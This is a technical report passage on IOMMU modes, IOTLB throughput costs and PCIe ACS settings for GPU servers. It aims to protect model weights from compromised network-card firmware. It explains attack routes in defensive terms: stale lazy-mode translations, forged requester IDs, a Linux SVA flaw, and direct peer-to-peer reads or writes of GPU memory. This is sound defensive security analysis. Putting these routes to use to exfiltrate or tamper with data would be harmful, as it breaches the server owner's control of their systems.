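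Shadow buffers also keep old data. If an attacker takes over a card's firmware, the card can read whatever earlier transfers left in its pool. Markuze and colleagues don't count this as a flaw because they assume the device was malicious from the start and so had already seen the data. But if a card is compromised after months of normal work, the pool could contain traffic from before the attack.

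When Linux uses a bounce buffer for an untrusted device, it fills the unused part of the bounce page with zeros, maps the buffer for one transfer and unmaps it afterwards. Linux always uses strict mode for these devices, so both copying and strict mode can slow their transfers. In the Boston group's tests on a physical server, strict mode reached 71% of lazy mode's throughput on its own and 67% with bounce buffers, so most of the slowdown came from strict mode.

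In *DMAAUTH*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) propose adding a hardware unit that checks a cryptographic signature in every DMA address. The kernel signs the address when it maps a buffer and records the buffer's exact limits. The unit rejects requests that fall outside those limits or arrive after the buffer is unmapped. The signature covers only the upper part of the address, because devices often add an offset to the address they receive. An FPGA prototype reduced throughput by 1.0% and increased CPU use by 1.8%. The researchers assume that GPUs and their firmware are trustworthy, which an AI server's owner may not want to do. Like the Boston design, DMAAUTH needs new hardware, so existing servers can't use it.

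### Lazy mode and compromised firmware

In 2019, Zhen Lei of Huawei proposed making lazy mode the default on Arm as well, because network cards faster than 25 gigabits a second struggled to reach full speed in strict mode. *Re* (Brucker, 2019), a reply on the kernel mailing list, records the main arguments. Brucker, an Arm engineer, objected that most users wouldn't notice the weaker protection. Lei suggested limiting lazy mode to trusted devices with trusted drivers. Brucker answered that a malicious driver in the kernel would have "much easier ways to corrupt the system", and that Linux should at least forbid lazy mode for devices marked as untrusted, which it now does.

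Brucker's argument is convincing for drivers, because a driver runs inside the kernel and can already reach all of memory. It doesn't apply to device firmware, which can reach only the memory that the IOMMU allows. An attacker who controls a network card's firmware can use an old translation to access data that the card couldn't otherwise read or change.

Linux bases trust on the port a device is attached to, so a ConnectX card in an internal slot stays trusted after someone replaces its firmware. The card can then repeatedly try to read through old translations, and one attempt every 10 milliseconds adds up to more than eight million a day. A successful read causes no IOMMU fault, but failed attempts do, so repeated faults at addresses the card used recently are a warning sign.

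Lazy mode is still far safer than passthrough. It makes little difference to data the card already handles, such as weights the server loads through it.

Strict mode should add little delay when a server loads weights, because each transfer is large. Suppose a program reads 1 TB into host memory through 64 MB buffers and unmaps each buffer once, for a total of about 15,600 unmappings. Rajapaksha and colleagues measured an average of 2,548 processor cycles to discard a translation on an Intel Xeon server and 6,968 on an AMD EPYC server. If each buffer needs one discard command, strict mode would add about 17 milliseconds on the Intel server and 39 on the AMD one. It should also slow RDMA only slightly, because applications usually keep the same memory registered for many transfers.

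Strict mode slows ordinary network traffic considerably, because a server may unmap millions of small buffers a second. On a 200-gigabit link, it reduced throughput by 29% compared with lazy mode. The owner of a server with valuable model weights should start with strict mode everywhere and allow lazy mode only for cards whose measured slowdown is unacceptable.

### Stale kernel entries under shared virtual addressing

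Strict mode works only if the kernel notifies the IOMMU of every relevant change. Until recently, Linux didn't do this for shared virtual addressing (SVA), a feature that lets a device use the same virtual addresses as a program. With SVA, the IOMMU reads the program's CPU page tables instead of separate tables for the device.

On x86, a program's page tables also contain entries for the kernel's memory. A device using SVA can't access that memory, but the IOMMU blocks the attempt only at the end of its page-table walk, after it has cached the locations of the kernel's lower-level tables. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-71089* (2026), Linux didn't notify the IOMMU when it freed one of these tables and reused the page. The IOMMU could then read the page's new contents as table entries. If an attacker controlled those contents, a device might gain access to any physical address. The IOMMU could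 also corrupt the page by marking the supposed table entries as used.

The flaw dates back to Linux 5.2 and has a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. MITRE's record listed no known exploitation as of June 2026. Linux 5.15.200, 6.1.163, 6.6.120, 6.12.64 and 6.18.4 fix the flaw by turning SVA off on x86, which makes it unavailable to programs that need it. Distributions may add the fix without adopting these version numbers, as openEuler's *[PATCH OLK-6.6] iommu* does for a 6.6 kernel, so administrators should check their distributor's security notices.

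Lu (2025), in *[PATCH v7 8/8] iommu/sva*, provides a fix that keeps the feature. The kernel now clears the IOMMU's cached entries before it frees any of these tables, which makes it safe to turn SVA back on for x86. The patch doesn't cover one rare case, in which an administrator removes certain memory from a running machine, but ordinary users can't trigger it. The main version of Linux includes the patch.

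## Measuring what the IOMMU costs at high throughput

Published measurements of IOMMU translation range from no slowdown to a loss of more than half of a server's network throughput. The results vary because translation slows a server in several ways, and each depends on the traffic. One of these is discarding old translations, which lazy mode postpones. IOMMU translation probably slows GPU training only a little overall, because most of the traffic between GPUs can avoid host memory.

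### Where the time goes

Part of the cost is CPU time, because the kernel has to create and later remove each mapping. Peleg, Morrison and colleagues studied how this work slows down when many cores do it at once in *Utilizing the IOMMU Scalably* (2015). They kept a cache of recently freed IOVAs so that the cores didn't have to search a shared tree for each new one. In strict mode, the CPU also spends time waiting for the IOMMU to discard each old translation.

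Translation also delays the device's own requests, especially after an IOTLB miss, when the IOMMU has to walk the page tables. *Understanding Host Interconnect Congestion* (Agarwal et al., 2022) puts the latency of an IOTLB hit at a few nanoseconds and of a miss at a few hundred nanoseconds to a microsecond. The CPU isn't involved in the walk, so a server can lose throughput this way while its cores are partly idle.

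These delays matter because PCIe allows only a limited amount of data in flight. Farshin and Rizzo, in *Characterizing IOTLB Wall for Multi-100-Gbps Linux-based Networking*, a 2024 conference talk, estimate the limit at 32 to 64 KB in each direction. A write takes up part of this buffer until memory accepts it, so the highest possible throughput is:

buffer size ÷ (memory time + translation time)

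With a 32 KB buffer, a card can sustain 200 Gb/s only if the average write finishes within 1.3 microseconds. If memory alone takes 1 microsecond, the limit is 262 Gb/s, more than the link can carry. Adding an average of 0.33 microseconds for translation lowers the limit to 197 Gb/s, and adding 0.66 lowers it to 158 Gb/s. Translation therefore doesn't reduce throughput until the limit drops below the speed of the link, so a test at half load may show no slowdown. Once the limit is below the link speed, every extra miss slows the card.

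### How many pages a fast link touches

At 400 Gb/s, a card moves 50 GB a second. If the data fill whole 4 KB pages (4,096 bytes), the card accesses about 12.2 million pages a second, compared with about 24,000 if the pages are 2 MB.

| Link speed | 4 KB pages per second | Time per 4 KB page | 2 MB pages per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Gb/s | 6.1 million | 164 ns | 11,900 |
| 400 Gb/s | 12.2 million | 82 ns | 23,800 |
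| 800 Gb/s | 24.4 million | 41 ns | 47,700 |

Intel doesn't publish the size of its IOTLBs. *Overcoming the IOTLB wall for multi-100-Gbps Linux-based networking* (2023) cites experiments that suggest 64 entries on some processors and about 330 nanoseconds for a miss. At that latency, with one miss per 4 KB page, the IOMMU would need about four page-table walks in progress at all times to keep up with 400 Gb/s, and eight for 800 Gb/s. With 2 MB pages at 400 Gb/s, it would need to start only one walk every 42 microseconds, and the same 64 entries would cover 128 MB instead of 256 KB.

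Real traffic usually needs more translations than the table shows. The card also reads descriptors and writes completion records, and a 4 KB transfer that doesn't start on a page boundary touches two pages. The simulated AI accelerator in *Mitigating the Bandwidth Wall via Data-Streaming System-Accelerator Co-Design* (Liu, Zapater and Atienza, 2026) avoids touching a second page by reading matrices in page-aligned 4 KB blocks, so each block needs at most one lookup.

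### The limit at 200 gigabits a second

*Overcoming the IOTLB wall* measured TCP throughput over 384 connections between two workstations joined by a 200-gigabit cable. The receiver had an Intel Ice Lake processor and a ConnectX-6 card, and ran Linux 5.15 in lazy mode. With the IOMMU off, it reached about 185 Gb/s before the CPU ran out of capacity. With the IOMMU on, it started dropping packets at about 130 Gb/s and levelled off at about 150 Gb/s, although 40% of its CPU capacity was unused. Across different packet sizes, the IOMMU reduced throughput by up to 20%.

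The researchers counted IOTLB misses per megabyte to compare tests at different speeds. Standard Ethernet packets carry up to 1,500 bytes, and the driver put two in each page. A megabyte of data therefore took up about 362 pages, but it caused about 420 misses. The additional misses came from higher levels of the page tables and from traffic spread over many queues. When the researchers raised the packet size to 3,690 bytes, misses fell to about 360 per megabyte, and packet drops began at about 150 Gb/s instead of 130.

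Dropped packets make the problem worse. After a loss, the kernel holds later packets until the sender resends the missing one, so the driver gets its buffers back in a different order. Neighbouring buffers then stop sharing a cached translation. In one test, deliberately dropping about 3% of packets increased translation cache misses by up to 2.5 times. More misses cause more drops, so a server can get stuck at low throughput.

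Network cards have features that reduce the number of translations. With TCP segmentation offload, the kernel passes the card up to 64 KB at a time and the card divides it into packets. This kept misses at about 300 per megabyte for every packet size. Without it, sending lost even more throughput than receiving did. Large receive offload, the equivalent for incoming data, also reduced misses for small packets but didn't restore the lost throughput.

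The loss also depends heavily on the processor, so a measurement from one server doesn't reliably predict the loss on another. At 100 Gb/s, the Ice Lake machine reached full speed with translation on, but machines with the older Skylake and Cascade Lake processors didn't. An AMD EPYC processor from 2021 lost little to translation at 200 Gb/s, though it reached full speed only with packets larger than 3,000 bytes.

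Using 2 MB mappings for incoming data removed most of the throughput loss. Throughput was 5% lower than with the IOMMU off for 1,500-byte packets and almost the same for larger ones. Misses fell by up to a factor of ten. But the benefit can fade if the driver keeps reusing a fixed set of buffers. In a test with 512 large pages per queue, misses began to rise after about two minutes as the buffers became scrambled.

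The prototype also weakens protection. When it can't recycle a 4 KB piece of a large page, it returns the piece to the kernel but leaves it mapped. The card can then reach whatever the kernel stores there next, possibly for much longer than in lazy mode. The researchers suggest taking these buffers from a separate pool that the kernel uses only for devices. A server that holds valuable weights would need that change before using the method.

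### When RDMA traffic suffers too

Ordinary TCP traffic incurs both the CPU overhead and the IOTLB misses. A 200-gigabit link can deliver 16 million standard packets a second, and each one needs a buffer. Drivers try to reuse buffers without unmapping them, but in the 2023 tests the ConnectX and Intel drivers often had to allocate new pages. The ConnectX driver used up a reserve of 1 GB per queue in about 100 seconds.

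RDMA avoids most of the CPU overhead because applications keep the same buffers registered. If the card keeps using a few large buffers with 2 MB mappings, their translations should stay in the IOTLB.

RDMA can still slow down if the application uses more registered memory than the IOTLB can cover. Agarwal and colleagues tested a similar case at Cornell and Google, using Google's own network software instead of RDMA. Like RDMA, it registered its buffers once and kept them mapped. Forty machines sent data to one server with a Skylake processor, a 100-gigabit card and a 128-entry IOTLB. Without translation, the server received 92 Gb/s, the most the link could carry after protocol overheads. With translation on and more than eight receiving threads, the active mappings no longer fitted in the IOTLB, and throughput fell by up to 15% with 2 MB pages and by more than 30% with 4 KB pages. A single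 packet could cause up to six misses, because the card also had to reach its descriptors, completion records and acknowledgements.

The server also dropped up to 3% of packets because its senders slowed down too late. They reacted only when the delay at the receiver reached 100 microseconds, but the card's 1 MB buffer could fill in less than 90. An administrator who sees such drops might blame the network, although the bottleneck is inside the server.

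*Host Congestion Control* (Agarwal, Krishnamurthy and Agarwal) reports similar or worse results with RDMA over Ethernet, but it doesn't separate the loss caused by translation from the loss caused by competition for memory bandwidth. In the 2022 tests, programs that used memory heavily reduced network throughput by about 15% without pressure on the IOMMU and by about 25% with it. Switching to passthrough would have recovered less than half of the 25% loss.

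### Making each miss cheaper

Researchers have been trying to reduce these costs for more than a decade. Malka, Amit and colleagues (2015), in *rIOMMU*, reported that the IOMMU could reduce throughput by a factor of up to ten. They proposed a simpler IOMMU with a flat table instead of a tree, which works because network cards use their buffers in a predictable order. Their design reached 77% to 100% of the throughput measured with no IOMMU, but it needs new hardware. DAMN, a 2018 software-only design by Markuze and others, gives network drivers permanently mapped buffers. But it changes a central data structure in the Linux kernel, which is probably one reason Linux hasn't adopted it.

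A more recent design keeps strict mode and works on existing servers. Rubin, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Fast & Safe IO Memory Protection*, start from the fact that strict mode can't avoid misses, because the kernel keeps discarding translations. They shorten the page-table walks instead. If the IOMMU's other caches already hold the upper levels of the page tables, a walk takes one memory read instead of four. The design, described in xlab-uiuc's *F&S*, makes three changes to Linux:

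- The kernel gives the buffers in each ring consecutive IOVAs, so their translations share the same upper-level tables.
- It clears the caches of those tables only when the tables' structure changes, not every time it unmaps a buffer.
- It unmaps all the buffers of one descriptor together, which saves CPU time.

According to Rubin and colleagues, this removes almost all the overhead of strict protection. The public code is a patch for Linux 6.0.3, so the owner of a current GPU server would have to adapt it and maintain a custom kernel.

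Tests on a very different machine, a small embedded chip, support the idea. In *Evaluating IOMMU-Based Shared Virtual Addressing for RISC-V Embedded Heterogeneous SoCs* (2025), when memory was slow, translation added 17.6% to the running time of a matrix multiplication and 81.3% to that of a heat simulation. Matrix multiplication slowed less because it reuses data it has already fetched. Keeping page-table entries in the chip's shared cache reduced the overhead to less than 2% in every test.

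### The operators' case for passthrough

The strongest published figure in favour of passthrough comes from ESnet, the US Department of Energy's network for scientific data. ESnet's *Boot Settings (Grub)* (2025) recommends passthrough (`iommu=pt`) for any server with a network card of 100 Gb/s or faster. Tierney's *Recent Linux Improvements* (2025) reports that on AMD servers with Linux 5.15 and 9,000-byte packets, the setting raised the throughput of eight parallel streams from 80 to 181 Gb/s.

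The cause of the gain is less clear because ESnet didn't publish IOTLB or CPU measurements with the result. The loss could have come from mapping, invalidation or IOTLB misses. The 2023 study used the same kernel version on an AMD processor and found only a small loss, so ESnet's servers may have had a problem that a different driver or processor would avoid.

ESnet also presents `iommu=pt` as a way to enable the IOMMU, without mentioning that it stops the IOMMU from restricting which memory the host's own devices can access. The same page tells readers to consult their security team before turning off the CPU's protections against attacks such as Spectre, and passthrough deserves the same warning. Even if the result is accurate, it supports only using passthrough, not turning the IOMMU off.

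### How to measure the cost on one server

A useful test changes only the IOMMU mode and keeps the kernel, firmware and card settings the same.

1. Choose the CPU cores carefully. Tierney had trouble getting consistent results at first, and recommends running the application and the card's interrupts on separate cores. Both should be on the CPU socket closest to the card.
2. Test passthrough, lazy and strict mode, and check the IOMMU group's type each time. Passthrough is the baseline. The machine at the other end should stay in one mode throughout.
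3. Run ordinary TCP traffic, then RDMA to host memory, then RDMA to GPU memory. Finish with the server's real work, including loading data and saving checkpoints (copies of a model's state during training).
4. Raise the traffic in steps until throughput stops rising, first with one card and then with all of them.
5. Repeat each test several times, and let at least one run last ten minutes or more. The 2023 study mostly used five one-minute runs, which would have missed the slowdown that began after two minutes.

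The size of the RDMA buffers can determine whether a test shows any throughput loss. A test that keeps reusing a 64 KB buffer needs only 16 translations with 4 KB pages, so it may show no loss even on a server where the IOMMU would slow the real workload. The test buffers should be as large and as numerous as those of the actual job.

On Intel servers, the `pcm-iio` tool counts IOTLB hits and misses, and on AMD servers Linux's `perf` tool can read similar counters. The tester should divide the misses by the megabytes transferred, and also record CPU use, memory bandwidth and the packets that the card drops. Together, these measurements usually indicate the cause of a slowdown.

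| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Cores are fully busy, but only with translation on | mapping and invalidation | larger packets, segmentation offload, then lazy mode |
| Cores have spare capacity, misses rise and the card drops packets | IOTLB misses | 2 MB mappings, fewer active buffers |
| The card also drops packets in passthrough, and memory is busy | competition for memory bandwidth | moving other work to the second CPU |
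| Only transfers to GPU memory are slow, in every mode | the route through the PCIe switches | checking the switch settings |

The IOTLB miss rate can be misleading on its own. *Optimizing Dataplane OS through Intra-host Network Analysis*, an undated draft, describes a test that sent 64-byte packets from 2 MB pages. With one sending core, the card read 16 Gb/s and each read took 1,627 nanoseconds, which implies about 26,000 bits in flight, or 51 reads of 64 bytes. A second core raised this to 96 reads, but throughput grew by only a quarter because each read took 52% longer. The miss rate stayed at about 36%. The draft attributes the added delay to requests queueing for page-table walks, but the counters don't prove this. Running the same test in passthrough would show how much of the delay came from translation.

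### What this means for GPU training

Most of these studies measured data moving between a network card and host memory, but GPU training mostly moves data between GPUs. In a DGX B300, NVLink and GPUDirect RDMA can move that data without sending it through the CPU. The IOMMU doesn't slow the data down when it takes such a path, although the network card may still keep its descriptors in host memory. Some of the worst slowdowns blamed on the IOMMU, such as 85 Gb/s instead of 390 Gb/s, come from switch settings that send this traffic through the CPU.

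Training still uses host memory to load data and save checkpoints. Suppose a job spends 5% of its time waiting for such transfers. If IOMMU translation reduces their throughput by 20%, the transfers take 25% longer and the whole job takes 1.25% longer. With a throughput loss as large as ESnet's, the job would take about 6% longer. A job that keeps part of the model in host memory could lose more, because its GPUs read that memory throughout training.

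These estimates are uncertain for the newest servers. None of the studies above tested a card faster than 200 Gb/s, and a ConnectX-8 runs at 800 Gb/s. PCIe buffers roughly doubled in size between PCIe 3.0 and 4.0 and may be larger still in newer servers, so scaling up the old losses would not give a reliable estimate. Agarwal, Krishnamurthy and Agarwal calculate that a server's total PCIe bandwidth grew from 37% of its memory bandwidth in 2017 to 104% in 2023, and they expected it to reach 148% in 2026. Competition for memory bandwidth will therefore probably get worse whether or not the IOMMU is on.

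The evidence doesn't justify turning the IOMMU off for GPU training, and it justifies passthrough only where the owner has measured a serious loss that other remedies can't fix. Larger packets and card offloads are the easiest to try because they don't weaken protection. Large pages are the most promising for RDMA, and if the application fills each 2 MB page with its own buffers, the card gains no extra access. The owner should check the miss counters afterwards, because Linux network drivers may create 4 KB mappings even when the program's memory comes from large pages. If these changes aren't enough, the owner should try lazy mode for the affected card before passthrough.

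## Allowing or blocking direct traffic between GPUs and network cards

When a GPU and a network card are behind the same PCIe switch, data can pass between them without going through the CPU. GPUDirect RDMA is fastest on this route, but the IOMMU is in the CPU and can't check requests that don't reach it. The server's owner has to decide whether the switches may pass these requests directly between devices or must send them to the IOMMU first.

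### One transfer through a switch

Suppose data for a GPU arrives from another server. The GPU's memory window (BAR) starts at 0x220000000000, as on a B200 GPU that Yucesoy and Satzger (2025), in *Virtualizing NVIDIA HGX B200 GPUs with Open Source*, set up for virtual machines. The transfer follows the sequence in NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA*:

1. A program asks the network driver to register a buffer in GPU memory. NVIDIA's driver pins the buffer's pages, maps them into the GPU's window and returns their addresses.
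2. The network driver gives the card these addresses, for example 0x220040000000.
3. When the data arrive, the card sends a PCIe write to that address, just as it would for host memory.
4. The switch compares the address with the ranges behind its ports, finds the GPU's range and passes the write down to the GPU.
5. The GPU stores the data in its memory.

The write never reaches the root complex, so the IOMMU doesn't look up the card's requester ID, check a page table or log a fault. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PCI Peer-to-Peer DMA Support*, such traffic can stay entirely within the switches. Strict translation protects host memory from the card, but a compromised card can still send a read or write to any address in the GPU's window, whether or not a program registered a buffer there.

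NVIDIA's guide also says that GPUDirect RDMA works only with the IOMMU off or in passthrough mode. That seems out of date, because the same guide describes functions, added in CUDA 8.0, for platforms where devices use different addresses from the CPU, and NVIDIA recommends translated mode for its Grace servers.

### How much GPU memory a neighbour can reach

GPU memory windows used to be small. The smallest on NVIDIA's Kepler GPUs, the first to support GPUDirect RDMA, was 256 MB. According to NVIDIA's product brief, the PCIe version of the H100 has a 128 GiB window, which is larger than its 80 GB of memory. The B200 in Yucesoy and Satzger's server had a 256 GiB window. A B300 has 288 GB of memory, slightly more than 256 GiB, so a window that covered it all would have to be 512 GiB, the next power of two. NVIDIA lists 768 GB of address space for both the B200 and the B300, so we can't infer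 the B300's window size from that figure.

The size of the window sets only an upper limit on how much GPU memory a neighbour can reach. If the driver maps pages into the window only when programs pin them, a neighbour can reach only the pinned pages. These may stay pinned long after a transfer, because pinning can take milliseconds and NVIDIA advises programmers to keep buffers pinned for reuse. The driver may also map the GPU's whole memory into the window, and the GitHub issue *RTX4090 and RTX4060Ti no P2P* (Ivan04012025, 2025) describes an H100 driver mode that does this. This evidence is second-hand, but a defender should assume that all of the GPU's memory is exposed, including the weights.

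A network card could read all 80 GB of an H100's memory in about 1.6 seconds at 390 gigabits a second, the best rate in the tests below. It can use the direct route only to GPUs under its own switch. If a server has one GPU per switch and splits a model evenly over eight GPUs, one compromised card can read about an eighth of the weights this way. But the eight network cards are usually the same model, so an attacker who can replace the firmware on one can probably replace it on all of them.

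A card can also change the weights while the model is running. The GPU's error correction wouldn't reveal the change, because it detects bits that flip by accident, not valid writes. The file on the drive and any copy in host memory would stay correct, but the program would keep using the altered weights until it reloaded the correct ones.

The H100 exposes its control registers through BAR0, a 16 MiB window separate from the one for its memory. A device under the same switch that can write to these registers may be able to reconfigure the GPU. Likewise, a compromised GPU may be able to write to the registers of a network card or drive under that switch.

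### The ACS settings one by one

Access Control Services (ACS) are settings on root ports, on the downstream ports of PCIe switches and on cards with several functions. Martin (2025), in *PCI*, an Ubuntu version of a Linux patch by Vidya Sagar of NVIDIA, numbers them as follows:

| Bit | Setting | What the port does when it is on | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Source validation | blocks requests whose requester ID doesn't belong below the port | little or nothing |
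| 1 | Translation blocking | blocks requests marked as already translated | devices below the port can't use ATS |
| 2 | Request redirect | sends requests for a neighbouring device up towards the CPU | slower peer-to-peer transfers |
| 3 | Completion redirect | sends replies to a neighbouring device up as well | slower peer-to-peer reads |
| 4 | Upstream forwarding | keeps redirected traffic moving up when it passes through another switch | a longer route where switches are stacked |
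| 5 | Egress control | allows or blocks direct traffic to particular ports | Linux has no way to choose the ports |
| 6 | Direct translated | lets requests marked as already translated go straight across | the IOMMU doesn't check those requests |

Linux treats a device as isolated only if source validation, both redirects and upstream forwarding are on. If it has an IOMMU driver, it turns on all four by default at boot, whether or not the server runs virtual machines. In *PCI*, Gunthorpe (2026) confirms this for source validation. Linux also turns on translation blocking for devices it doesn't trust, or for all devices if the administrator has turned ATS off.

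The IOMMU depends on requester IDs being genuine, and source validation guards against forged ones. In an example from *Apply APM ACS quirk to XGene devices*, a mailing list discussion, a card at 01:00.0 sends a request with the ID 02:00.0, which belongs to a card behind another root port. If source validation is on, the port blocks the request because bus 02 isn't below it. Otherwise, the IOMMU may apply the other card's page tables. The reply to a read would go to the real 02:00.0, so the first card could mainly use the forged ID to write into the other card's buffers. Source validation checks only the bus number, so two functions of one card on the same bus can still use each other's IDs.

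Request redirect has the largest effect on both security and speed. When it is on, the write in the earlier example goes up to the root complex, and the IOMMU translates and checks the address. The root complex then sends the write back down the same link to the switch, which delivers it to the GPU. In translated mode, the IOMMU can limit the card to the buffers that programs have registered. In passthrough mode, traffic from the host's own devices takes the same route, but the IOMMU doesn't restrict it, so redirect slows the traffic and adds almost no protection.

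Completion redirect adds less protection, because a genuine reply contains only data that another device requested. Its main purpose is to stop replies from overtaking earlier writes that took the longer route.

The direct translated setting is for devices that use ATS. A card requests the GPU's real address from the IOMMU once, stores it, and marks later requests as already translated. The switch can then send those requests directly to the GPU while still redirecting all others. This restores the speed, but the switch has to rely on the card to mark requests correctly.

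The PCIe specification let manufacturers decide whether request redirect also covers memory in the switch and root ports themselves. Newer hardware has extra ACS Enhanced settings that make this explicit. Gunthorpe warns that older kernels set them to zero, which may break isolation on a new switch even when request redirect is on.

### What the detour cost on H100 servers

In *ATS vs IOMMU-regroup*, a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, Yan (2024) tested servers with eight H100 GPUs and eight 400-gigabit ConnectX-7 cards. In a standard RDMA benchmark with buffers in GPU memory, transfers between GPUs in different servers reached only about 85 Gb/s.

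| Position of the GPU and network card | Settings | Bare metal | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same switch | ACS on | 85 Gb/s | 85 Gb/s |
| Same switch | ACS off | 390 Gb/s | 85 Gb/s |
| Same switch | ATS on | 390 Gb/s | 390 Gb/s |
| Different switches, same CPU socket | ACS off | 255 Gb/s | 255 Gb/s |
| Different CPU sockets | ACS off | 250 Gb/s | 250 Gb/s |

At these rates, sending all 80 GB of a GPU's memory takes 1.6 seconds with ACS off and 7.5 seconds with it on. A training job that constantly exchanges data between servers would be noticeably slower with ACS on.

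Turning ACS off didn't help the virtual machine, because its network card uses the guest's addresses. The switch can't match these to the GPU, so it still passes the requests up to the IOMMU. With ATS, the card gets the real address and the switch can deliver the request directly. In the end, Yan recommends turning on ACS, the IOMMU, ATS and the direct translated setting together.

Address translation, which Yan blames for the slow results, can't be the whole explanation, because the virtual machine reached 255 Gb/s when the GPU and card were under different switches, and that traffic also passes through the IOMMU. Sending data up a link and back down the same one seems to cause the slowdown. An owner who has to keep ACS on and ATS off could therefore try pairing each GPU with a card under a different switch, which might triple the throughput. The slides don't show whether all eight pairs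 can reach 255 Gb/s at once, so the owner would need to test them together.

In a second, unlabelled set of results in the slides, turning ACS off on bare metal raised throughput only from 85 to 120 Gb/s. The talk mentions Dell and Supermicro layouts and problems with switch and card firmware, so these figures may come from another server model or an earlier firmware version.

A user's report on NVIDIA's forum, *GPUDirect RDMA Bandwidth Bottleneck (~38Gbps) on ASUS WS X299 SAGE/10G*, shows the same effect on much older hardware. With a Tesla T4 GPU and a 100-gigabit BlueField-2, throughput rose from 38 to 92 Gb/s when the user turned off ACS on the motherboard's switches.

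### How the settings determine IOMMU groups

If a device can reach a neighbour without passing through the IOMMU, Linux should put both in one group. *iommu groups inside and out* (2014) explains that ACS has to be on at every step between a device and the IOMMU. If one step lacks it, Linux must treat all the devices below that step as able to reach each other. Stricter ACS settings therefore produce smaller groups, which lets a host assign devices to different customers more freely.

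However, the IOMMU groups that Linux lists can be wrong. Martin notes that Linux forms them only once, when it first detects the devices. If an administrator turns ACS off after startup, a GPU and a network card may still appear in separate groups even though they can now read and write each other's memory. Anyone checking a server has to look at the ACS settings of every switch port as well as the groups.

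Changing the settings during startup may not help either. *Fix incorrect iommu_groups with PCIe ACS* (Gunthorpe, 2025) describes a switch with device A behind one port and device B behind another. With ACS off on both ports, Linux still gave each device its own group. Gunthorpe, an NVIDIA engineer, calls this "a serious failure for the VFIO security model" because a host could assign A and B to different customers.

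This mistake happened partly because Linux checked only the path from each device up to the CPU. A port's ACS settings limit where the device below it can send requests, but they don't stop other devices from reaching that device. Suppose a switch has a GPU behind a port with every isolation setting on and a drive behind a port with ACS off. The GPU's path looks safe, but the drive can send requests straight to the GPU. Gunthorpe's patch therefore treats a whole switch as unisolated if any of its downstream ports allows direct traffic.

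Gunthorpe expects the correction to enlarge groups on existing servers, which could stop some virtual machines from starting. Another kernel change had a similar effect. In *Enable ACS only after configuring IOMMU for OF platforms*, an operator reported in April 2026 that an update had cut the number of groups on some servers from about 90 to 60. Devices meant for a virtual machine now shared groups with other devices, so the management software would not start the virtual machine. Administrators should compare the groups before and after each kernel update. If two devices can reach each other directly but have separate groups, the kernel probably has the fault Gunthorpe describes.

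### Why overriding the groups doesn't isolate devices

Williamson (2013) proposed a boot option, `pcie_acs_override`, that can split a GPU and a drive in the same group in software. It makes Linux assume that chosen devices have ACS. Williamson argued that too many chipsets lacked ACS, and that some hardware isolated its devices without declaring it. The option prints a warning that it may allow peer-to-peer DMA without IOMMU protection.

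Bjorn Helgaas, who reviewed the patch, objected that most users couldn't know whether the option was safe on their hardware, and worried that it offered "an easy way to pretend isolation exists". The objection is convincing, because the option changes only Linux's record of the hardware and the switch still routes requests as before. If the hardware does isolate its devices, a permanent entry for it in the kernel, which Williamson also offered manufacturers, is the better solution.

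The forum user with the Tesla T4 had set this option hoping for more speed, but it had no effect on the direct route between the GPU and the network card. Throughput stayed at 38 Gb/s until the user changed the switch itself.

Red Hat's *IOMMU Strategies and Use Cases* adds that bypassing the groups makes a system impossible to support, because isolation failures can be rare and very hard to trace. A server that assigns devices to several customers should never use the option. If a group is too large, the owner can turn on ACS where the hardware supports it, move a card to another slot or assign the whole group to one customer. Assigning the whole group may cause problems, since Gunthorpe reported in 2026 that groups of several devices didn't fully work with virtual machine software.

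### NVIDIA's advice for bare metal and virtual machines

In the troubleshooting guide for NCCL, its GPU communication library, NVIDIA tells owners of bare-metal servers to turn off ACS on the PCIe switches. The operating system can turn off ACS while the IOMMU stays on. On Broadcom's PLX switches, it has to turn ACS off again after each restart.

NVIDIA's example script turns off every ACS setting on every device that has them, which is more than GPUDirect RDMA needs. The script removes source validation, so a compromised card might use a drive's requester ID to write into the drive's buffers in host memory, even in strict mode. It also allows direct traffic between devices that don't need to exchange data.

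The Linux boot parameter `pci=config_acs`, which Sagar's patch adds, gives administrators more precise control by letting them set each ACS bit individually on chosen ports. They can turn off the redirects between a GPU and its network card while leaving source validation on. Because the parameter takes effect before Linux forms the IOMMU groups, a kernel with Gunthorpe's correction can also list those groups accurately.

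For virtual machines, NVIDIA says that ACS must stay on and recommends turning on ATS in the network cards. ACS is necessary because an address used by a guest may match the real address range of another device on the switch. Without ACS redirection, the switch would deliver the guest's request to that device by mistake.

### The settings for Grace Blackwell with ConnectX-8

Grace Blackwell servers with ConnectX-8 cards need a mixture of settings. Each card has an extra PCIe function, called the Data Direct interface, under the same switch as the GPU. The card's main function connects to the CPU separately. For bare metal, NVIDIA requires the following:

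| Port | Source validation | Request redirect | Completion redirect | Upstream forwarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge above the GPU | on | on | off | on |
| Bridge above the Data Direct interface | on | off | on | on |
| Grace root port above the GPU | off | on | on | on |

These settings let the network card's requests go straight to the GPU and the GPU's replies go straight back, but requests that the GPU starts must go up to the IOMMU. A compromised network card can therefore still reach the GPU's memory without an IOMMU check, while a compromised GPU can't reach the card directly. NVIDIA doesn't explain why source validation is off at the root port. The bridges below it still check requester IDs, so turning it off probably reduces protection only slightly.

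NVIDIA's `rdma_topo` tool generates the boot parameter for these settings and checks them after a restart. The administrator also has to remove `nvidia-acs-disable`, an older package that would force ACS off. The Data Direct route is on by default for the physical card, but the administrator has to turn it on for virtual functions, the separate interfaces that a host can assign to tenants' virtual machines.

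### Choosing settings for a server

The "isolation settings" here are source validation, both redirects and upstream forwarding.

| Situation | Ports of a GPU and its network card | All other ports |
|---|---|---|
| One tenant, trusted firmware | redirects off, source validation on | isolation settings on |
| Several tenants in virtual machines | isolation settings on, with ATS and direct translated | isolation settings on |
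| Network card firmware that the owner doesn't trust | isolation settings and translation blocking on, ATS off | isolation settings on |

On a server with one tenant, the direct route gives no other customer access to anything, and the owner has to trust only the network card's firmware. On Grace Blackwell, NVIDIA's one-way settings replace the first row. A server that runs a model entirely on its own eight GPUs may not need the direct route. Its GPUs exchange data over NVLink, so the owner can leave the isolation settings on with almost no slowdown.

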